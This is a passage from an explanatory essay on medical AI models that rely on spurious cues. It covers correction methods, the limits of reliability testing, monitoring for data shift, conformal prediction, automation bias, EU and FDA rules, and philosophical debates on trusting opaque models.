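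Developers can instead train on edited examples. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a program makes the smallest change to an image that reverses the model's answer. Someone must then judge whether the true answer has changed too. If the program only erased a marker that the model had linked to the disease, the patient is still sick, so developers add the edited scan to the training data with its original label. Enough such scans break the link between the marker and the disease. The method requires realistic edits and sound judgements about them, but not group labels.

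### How well the corrections hold up

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared these three methods and two others on image tasks. The other two find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, then either remove it or penalise the network for responding to it. The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard, with little data and a very strong link between the cue and the label. The link was also present in the validation set, which developers use to choose a method's settings.

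CFKD improved performance under changed conditions most consistently. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions, as CFKD does, generally beat Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study also applied Group DRO after the model had learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. The evidence for the ranking is therefore weaker than the evidence for the practical problems the researchers encountered.

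The main problem was that every method except CFKD needed group labels, and labelling thousands of images by hand is often infeasible. The researchers therefore also tried a program that sorts heat maps into clusters. In a simple case, where half of the images of the digit 0 were red, the program cleanly separated the images that a model had classified by colour from those it had classified by shape. It worked less well on more complicated features and very small groups.

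Small groups also made it hard to choose settings. A validation set of 200 patients from the first hospital would include about five sick patients without the marker. One patient would change that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a developer could easily choose the wrong settings by chance.

For text, UNMASK can supply the missing labels, because its patterns are pieces of code that can sort the training data into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the last layer of a classifier for toxic comments. The retrained classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 percent, the same as when the groups came from hand-labelled demographic information. It was still wrong on about 30 percent of its worst group, which is a serious problem.

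Some corrections don't use the cue. One is Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender describe but do not test. It trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. At the first hospital, a model that followed the marker would be wrong about exactly the 500 patients in the small groups. Counting each of them 19 times would make the marker useless as a predictor. With real data, the errors would also include mislabelled and unusually difficult cases, which would gain the same extra weight.

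Sakib and colleagues correct a language model's answers while it is running. They compare the answer the model favours in an early layer with the one it favours in the last layer, and use the difference to decide whether to strengthen the early preference, oppose it or do nothing. This fixed 17.7 percent of the errors on the discharge summaries and made 1.3 percent of the correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7 percent of the errors but made 47.5 percent of the correct answers wrong. With the correction, changing the gender word still altered 38 percent of the answers about high blood pressure, compared with 53.5 percent without it.

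### When no example contradicts the cue

Most of these methods need someone to suspect the cue, or data in which the cue is sometimes wrong. Suppose the marker agreed with the real sign and the diagnosis for every patient at the first hospital. The two small groups would then be empty, so Group DRO would have no poorly performing group to upweight, and nobody could assemble a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Just Train Twice would have no misclassified examples to upweight. A model that relied entirely on the marker would still have perfect worst-group accuracy.

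G-AUDIT would still flag the marker, but only if the hospital had recorded which scans carried one. A developer who suspected the marker could erase it from some scans and see whether the diagnoses changed. Without that suspicion, they would need to test the model on scans from a hospital that uses its markers differently.

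## Testing, monitoring and legal duties in high-stakes use

A record of thousands of cases without a mistake is evidence that a model is reliable, even when developers cannot rule out that it uses a hidden cue. However, this evidence supports a weaker claim than most people expect, and only for the conditions in which the model handled those cases.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every case, and one failure doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

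$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A test that turns up failures has to be longer:

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to claim 1 in 10,000 | Cases needed to claim 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
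| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

A system also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 30,000 cases, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If it fails once in 300,000, the chance is 90 percent. The cases must be independent, so ten scans from each of 3,000 patients are weaker evidence than one scan from each of 30,000.

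Such testing becomes infeasible for the most dangerous uses. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

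Their figures are based on ten inputs a second, as in flight control. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Many medical models are closer to the second case, because they score a patient once and can run quickly on stored records. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking a diagnosis can require a specialist's time or months of follow-up.

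Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test only if they already expected roughly a million before the test.

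That belief would need some other support, such as the developer's earlier successes. Under similar assumptions, if all of a company's ten previous systems met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. Testing a product under more stress than it will meet in use, as engineers in other fields can, works poorly for software because failures usually come from an unlucky combination of inputs instead of too much load.

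Repairs help less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before a repair or retraining is weak evidence that the new version is reliable.

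*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### A small gap in the test

The 3/n rule holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a system passes 30,000 cases and its developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. After release, 1 percent of cases come from a scanner that was not in the test, and the system fails on half of them. Even if it never fails on anything else, its overall failure rate is:

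$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

This is 0.5 percent, fifty times the bound. Testing another 30,000 cases from the old scanners would halve the bound without changing the true rate. If the original test had included cases from the new scanner in the right proportion, there would have been about 300 of them, and the system would have failed on about 150.

A system that fails half the time under some condition can meet a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only if that condition occurs in no more than 1 in 5,000 cases. Few developers know their future users well enough to be sure of that. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. A hospital therefore needs test results from its own patients and equipment, and some way to notice when either changes.

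### Detecting changed inputs

A basic monitor compares recent inputs with those from the test period and alerts staff if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no diagnoses, so it can detect a change within days, but only if the change affects what it compares.

The classifier described earlier relies on a printed marker. At the first hospital, half of the patients have the marker, half have the real sign of disease, and the two agree (both present or both absent) for 81.5 percent of patients. At the second hospital, which prints markers at random, each feature still appears in half of the patients, but the two agree for only 50 percent. A monitor that checks each feature separately would miss this change, but one that counts agreements would show a clear difference after about 100 patients.

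Checking every combination of features also produces more false alerts. If a hospital runs 40 independent checks a week and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alert, it will get at least one false alert in about a third of weeks. Staff may soon stop investigating alerts.

Even when an alert correctly detects a change, it doesn't show whether the change matters. Butler and colleagues note, for example, that software updates can alter a medical scanner's images enough to affect a model's performance. Recording rules also change. COVID-19 didn't have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A monitor that tracked diagnosis codes would have shown a rise in pneumonia, and someone would have had to work out why.

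Subasri and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on the records of seven Toronto hospitals in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025). Their monitor detected harmful shifts between types of hospital and sources of admission without using patients' outcomes. Updating the model after an alert improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. These results are encouraging, but the study used old records, so it did not test whether a busy hospital would investigate an alert or pause a model.

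### Estimating accuracy without waiting for outcomes

Hospitals would prefer to know a model's current accuracy before they learn the outcomes. The easiest estimate is the model's average confidence. A model that gives its answers an average probability of 90 percent should get about 90 percent of them right. This works only while the confidence is justified. At the second hospital, the marker classifier's average confidence would be 88 percent, but its accuracy would be 50 percent.

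In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without known answers. Using old cases with known answers, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on those cases. This gave better estimates than earlier methods on many image and text tasks, but they also proved that every such method depends on assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old ones.

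Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict failures even earlier, while a network was still training. The networks classified handwritten digits, and a coloured pixel in each training image indicated the correct digit. A simple program used quantities such as the network's loss and confidence to predict whether accuracy on images without the pixel was about to fall behind. It was right 74 percent of the time on new training runs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program's accuracy fell to 58 percent on a different type of network, so the method is far from ready for hospital use.

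The more reliable approach is to find out the true answer for a sample of cases. This is laborious because missed cases are rare, so staff must check many patients to detect an increase. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 2 percent of whom were sick, a fall in the model's sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent raised the number of missed cases from 20 to 80. If staff rechecked 300 randomly chosen patients whom the model had cleared, they would expect to find 0.7 missed cases before the fall and 2.7 after it, a difference they could easily attribute to chance. If they rechecked 3,000, they would expect to find about 7 and 27.

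Staff can save effort by rechecking more of the patients whose scores were just below the alarm threshold, then weighting the results so that these patients don't count too heavily. They still need to check some patients whose scores had high confidence, because a misleading cue can produce a score that is wrong despite its high confidence.

### Withholding an answer

A system can also pass a case to a person when it is unsure, and conformal prediction can do this with a guarantee. Developers keep n cases with known answers out of training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If they want the system to include the correct answer in at least a share 1 − α of cases, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. With 999 cases and a target of 98 percent, this is the 980th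 score.

For a new case x, the system outputs every answer y that the model considers likely enough:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1-\hat p(y\mid x) \le q\,\}, \qquad P\big(Y\in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The system gives an answer if the set contains only one, and refers the case to a person if it contains several or none. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model will often produce sets too large to be useful.

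The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 98 percent chance of being among the lowest 980. This reasoning fails under distribution shift because the new cases no longer come from the same source as the old ones.

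The table shows what would happen if the developers set a 98 percent target using patients from the first hospital. The system gives a single diagnosis when the sign and the marker agree. When they disagree, it lists both "disease" and "no disease" and refers the patient to a doctor.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive a single diagnosis | 81.5% | 50% |
| Single diagnoses that are wrong | 0.9% | 15% |
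| Patients whose set includes the correct answer | 99.25% | 92.5% |

The system misses its target at the second hospital, but the share of patients it refers rises from 18.5 to 50 percent, which staff would notice. Staff would get no such warning from a classifier that used only the marker. With a 90 percent target, it would give each patient at both hospitals a single diagnosis, and the share of correct diagnoses would fall from 95 to 50 percent.

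In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues showed that reweighting the old cases restores the guarantee if developers know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Reweighting does not help when the marker's relationship with the disease changes. Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over all patients, so a system could meet a 90 percent target while missing the correct answer for everyone in a group that makes up 10 percent of patients.

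### Falling back on a rule or a person

A less accurate rule can be a good backup if its accuracy depends on fewer conditions. For example, the real sign is equally accurate at both hospitals, so it would be a useful backup for the marker classifier.

Human review is the more common backup, and a hospital has to plan for the time it takes. If the hospital expects the system to refer 1,850 of every 10,000 patients to doctors and the system suddenly refers 5,000, the doctors may not be able to review them carefully. A shift in the data therefore increases the need for human review while also making the model's remaining answers less accurate.

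Adding a person also reduces errors less than it would if the person and the model made mistakes independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems in which separate teams write different versions of the same program so that one version can catch the other's mistakes. The versions often fail together because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose a model and a doctor are each wrong for 1 percent of patients. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for 1 patient in 10,000. But if all the mistakes occur among the hardest 5 percent of patients, each is wrong for a fifth of that group. Both are then wrong for 1 patient in 500 overall, even if their mistakes within the group are independent.

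Doctors are even less independent after seeing the model's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

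Explaining a biased model's predictions did not clearly help clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues. The 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and some saw predictions from models with a built-in bias, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. When clinicians also saw a heat map of what the model had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

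Both experiments used prepared cases, whereas doctors in a hospital can order another test or ask a colleague. But the results are a strong reason not to treat a doctor's agreement with a model as an independent check. When a hospital samples cases to measure a model's accuracy, the reviewers should make their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

People may also lose the skills they need to take over when an AI system fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload between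 the two periods could explain part of the fall.

### How much hospitals check

There is little evidence that monitoring catches failures in daily use, partly because many hospitals do little of it. According to *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), 65 percent of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61 percent had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had evaluated it for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single evaluation, so fewer may have been monitoring continuously.

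Regulatory clearance does not mean that an AI medical device has been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only 3 had an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. The other devices are not necessarily harmful. Some measure or display things without much effect on treatment, and the search may have missed studies that do not name the device clearly. But a hospital usually cannot look up whether a device has helped patients elsewhere.

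Work on a common approach has only recently begun. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said that buyers should decide how to spot a failing device and who may withdraw it from use. The second decision is easy to neglect, but monitoring is of little use if nobody who sees the alerts has the authority to switch off the model.

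### Duties under the EU AI Act

The main technical requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some products that already need safety approval and come under Annex I, such as many medical devices.

Article 10 covers data, and several of its requirements address the design shortcuts directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text of the law as amended in July 2026, developers must have suitable practices for examining:

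- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them;
- what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which covers the choice of a proxy;
- possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A developer who trained a model on one hospital's patients would have to consider whether they resemble the patients at the hospitals that will buy it. The article does not require a causal model.

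The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data.

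The article gives no figure for an appropriate level and no method for measuring it. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses machine learning research to examine how difficult these provisions may be to implement, and is meant to help the people writing the technical standards. Until those standards exist, a developer could declare 95 percent accuracy from an in-distribution test, and whether that was enough would be open to argument.

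Neither article applied to high-risk systems yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system after the rules apply, even if the patients and equipment around it have changed.

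The 2026 regulation also lets developers, and in some cases the organisations that use AI, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This permission removes one obstacle to measuring accuracy separately for each group. The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on their monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

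### Duties under US medical device rules

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling a medical device, and again before making a significant change to it. This is difficult for AI because a model may need retraining to keep up with new scanners or patients. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some changes in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get changes to a device authorised in advance. Their plan describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test each one, and how it could affect safety and effectiveness. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, they can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,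 point out that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

A manufacturer could, for example, plan to retrain a model on images from new scanners and release the update only if it passes a specified test. Such a plan encourages developers to decide in advance what counts as success, but it covers only the changes they foresaw. It also covers only changes to the model, so it does not by itself ensure that anyone notices if a hospital's patients change while the model stays the same.

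The document is guidance, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Separate, binding rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and require hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. These rules work best when a failure is obvious. If both the model and the doctor miss a disease, nobody may ever connect the patient's death with the device.

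The FDA is still considering how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It asked for views on these questions in a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026 (FDA, 2026). Testing such a device is harder than testing a classifier, because the device can word the same answer in many ways and someone has to judge whether each version is correct and safe.

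## Whether a system nobody fully understands can be trusted

Hospitals can test a model, monitor it and report its failures without knowing how it reaches its answers. Some philosophers think enough evidence from testing and monitoring justifies relying on the model. Others, including some computer scientists, want somebody to be able to follow the calculation for serious decisions. They disagree partly because "trust" can mean more than expecting a system to work.

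### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. People can also rely on others without relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier also considers shoppers who must keep buying food after someone has poisoned some of it. They no longer trust the people around them, but they may rely on new security guards to frighten poisoners away.

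People can rely on a model's regular behaviour, much as Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk, without the model having any good will towards them. They need evidence that the behaviour will continue. The model's developer can have good will towards its customers, and a hospital depends on the developer for things it cannot easily check, such as whether the company will admit to a fault it discovers after the sale.

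In Baier's account, trusting people means giving them some control over something one values and some discretion in looking after it. They can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple oversteps, however kind the intention, as does a developer who tries to improve a hospital's model by retraining it without telling anyone.

Politi thinks AI should be more than reliable because people increasingly use it in their own reasoning. Unlike a hammer, which only has to drive nails, an AI system should also be harmless, fair and to some extent explainable. Politi therefore takes dependability to include both reliability and trustworthiness. But a hospital can test a model for harm and unfairness without assuming it has good will. It is harder to replace the conversation after a failure, when asking a colleague for reasons helps to distinguish an honest mistake from a betrayal.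 A tool has no reasons to give, so people have to ask those who built it or chose to use it.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

One argument for relying on tested performance comes from medicine. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, can show that a drug helps without showing how. Zittrain points out in *Intellectual Debt* that aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Doctors have also prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods without being sure why it works.

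Theories can also mislead. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because more of the people taking them developed lung cancer than those taking a placebo. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their makers presumably had a good reason to try each one.

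Philosophers who make this argument add that experienced doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements. They want hospitals to limit each model to the tasks on which it has been shown to work, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards, rather than use any model with a high score. Under those conditions, insisting on a simpler but less accurate model would harm the patients it misdiagnosed.

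### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) provide a theory for this position in *Grounds for Trust*. They start with computer simulations, which are often "epistemically opaque", meaning that nobody can access and check every step that would justify the result. If justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most simulation results.

Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting a theory of knowledge from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman compares two espresso machines, one reliable and one unreliable, that each produce a good cup. The reliable machine's next cup will probably be good too, while the unreliable machine's good cup was luck. On Durán and Formanek's view, which they call computational reliabilism, scientists may believe a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time.

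When nobody fully understands a simulation, scientists need grounds for calling it reliable. They can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, and they can compare it with models built on different assumptions. They can also look at how well the same techniques have worked before and consult experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself.

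Their example compares two flu simulations. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, while the other moved groups of people between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population infected. This agreement is good evidence about timing because the simulations were built so differently. Agreement between trained models can be much weaker evidence. Ten networks trained on scans from the hospital with the printed marker might agree because they all rely on the marker.

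*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and explains why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it had an AUC of 0.954. To check that it had not memorised the pictures, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent.

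That check could not rule out a learned shortcut, because random labels break the link to a misleading cue as well as to a genuine sign. Durán's main objection is that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, so nothing known about crime supports reading criminality from a face. Durán therefore asks for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection to scientific knowledge of the subject, and scrutiny by the relevant communities. A model can meet these demands even if its inner workings are opaque, but its users have to understand the task.

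Durán and Formanek's theory has gaps because they cannot measure how much each source of evidence contributes and do not say where the chain of checking ends. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a few very serious errors can make a system unreliable even if they hardly affect its success rate. Durán answers this objection elsewhere, but a hospital still has to decide which errors it could never accept.

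Individual users still have responsibilities under the theory. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on it, argues that people responsible for a system cannot simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Trials that give an AI model to randomly chosen clinicians closely resemble drug trials, but they are rarer. Regulators normally expect trials before they approve a new drug, whereas Lunde found evaluations of patient outcomes for hardly any AI devices.

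Human biology is more stable than the conditions in which a medical AI model works. A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule and act on bodies that work in much the same way, but a model's inputs depend on scanners, treatment rules and recording habits, all of which can change within months. Antibiotics have a similar problem because bacteria evolve resistance to them, partly as a result of doctors prescribing them, so health services have to monitor whether the drugs still work. A model whose predictions alter treatment needs the same monitoring.

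Side-effect reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and suspecting the drug. A rash is easy to notice, but when a model misses a diagnosis, the patient can appear healthy. If the hospital keeps the inputs, though, investigators can rerun an old case through the model with one detail changed. Drugs don't allow this, because investigators cannot give the same patient a drug twice under identical conditions.

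A drug also comes with a list of approved uses. A sepsis model can have such a list, but people ask a general-purpose chatbot about almost anything, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. The argument from medicine is therefore fairly strong for a fixed model with a narrow task and weak for a general-purpose model that changes.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain uses the same comparison as a warning. Using an answer without knowing why it works creates what Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", which someone can clear later by finding the explanation. The debt is often worth taking on, as when a drug saves lives but nobody knows how it works. But Zittrain expects machine learning to increase the debt enormously, and sees three dangers.

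When nobody can explain how a system works, it is hard to predict how it will handle unusual inputs. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat in ways people could not see, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the recogniser classified it as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain argues that a system with some theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool.

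Systems that work well alone can also behave badly together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an ordinary book about flies from one group of Amazon sellers cost about $1.7 million. One seller always charged 99.83 percent of a rival's price, while the rival charged 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by:

$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268$$

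At that rate, a $100 book would cost about $125,000 after 30 days. Neither rule needed machine learning, and both sellers presumably understood their own rule, so making every model readable would not remove this danger. Someone also has to test the systems in combination, and there are soon too many combinations to test. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, not counting larger groups.

Zittrain worries most about research. Companies often have more useful data than universities do, and may be satisfied with answers that sell. If public funding also favours answers over explanations, fewer scientists will try to find out why the answers work.

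Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of the places where society depends on unexplained answers. Once enough of the public used a system, its data and algorithms would go to universities or be held in escrow by a third party. Researchers could then study the most worrying cases first. Health recommendations should be explained, though some answers, such as a pizza recipe, might never need to be. Companies would have to give up some secrecy, and somebody would have to pay the researchers.

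### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to avoid the debt where they can. A black box, in Rudin's sense, is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. One way to find such a list is to minimise:

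$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]+\lambda\,\text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the share of the n training cases that the model f gets wrong. The second is a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program that solves the problem above produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

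- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The three rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If staff enter 1 percent of items wrongly and the errors are independent, 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three items. A judge can see what the rules leave out, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

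The short list of rules has a serious weakness of its own, because it predicts arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Reading the rules does not correct for where the police make arrests, but it lets a defendant's lawyer see that the list predicts arrests and object to that, or to the use of sex in the first rule.

Many developers keep a black-box model and add a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some cases, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. The second model can also match the original's outputs while relying on different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Other explanations use heat maps, but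 in one example the map explaining why a picture might show a husky looked almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that interpretable models are generally no less accurate than others on noisy data in tables, contrary to the usual objection. In such data, people with identical records can have different outcomes. This noise limits how well any model can do, so many different models end up about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues found the same variety in underspecified training, but here it lets developers choose among the models. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), other researchers have found that such sets of models also contain some that do well on fairness, robustness or privacy.

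Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the input usually determines the answer. The case for simple rules is therefore much stronger for bail decisions than for reading X-rays. A hybrid model can send easy cases to a readable rule and the rest to a black box, but *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) found that equally accurate hybrids often differed in which people received a readable decision.

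A readable model may be worth using even if it is less accurate. Suppose it is right for 85 percent of patients everywhere, while a black box is right for 90 percent under familiar conditions and 60 percent under changed ones. The black box is more accurate overall unless the changed conditions apply to more than one patient in six. This comparison favors the readable model by assuming its accuracy is stable, since many simple rules also rely on correlations that can shift.

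Federico Cabitza, another contributor to *Machines We Trust*, doubts that explanations lead to better decisions. Politi reports his warning that a fully explainable system could make doctors overconfident in it and mentally lazy. Cabitza also notes that patients trust many experts who partly reconstruct their reasons afterward. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model, is consistent with his doubt about explanations. It is weaker evidence against interpretable models, because a heat map is the kind of added explanation that Rudin also rejects.

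Cabitza suggests making systems less convenient, for instance by offering several answers so that the doctor has to choose. Politi objects that this would hardly work for a self-driving car, which has to act by itself, and doubts that one account of trustworthy AI can cover both kinds of system.

### Paying the ethical debt

Rudin's proposal resembles one of the remedies Cristianini offers for the design shortcuts. Software engineers take on "technical debt" when they save time now in a way that will require expensive repairs later. Cristianini's "ethical debt" is the future cost of repairing the harm a system does to people, such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy. The people harmed often had no say in whether to take the shortcut.

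| What builders skipped | Proposed remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling causes | Require causal or explainable models for some decisions | Lower accuracy, and no automation where nobody can build such a model |
| Making data for the purpose | Certify where data come from and what they are suitable for | Checking and labelling data, perhaps as carefully as in a drug trial |
| Asking people what they want | In some domains, learn only from what users deliberately communicate | More effort for users and less feedback for developers |

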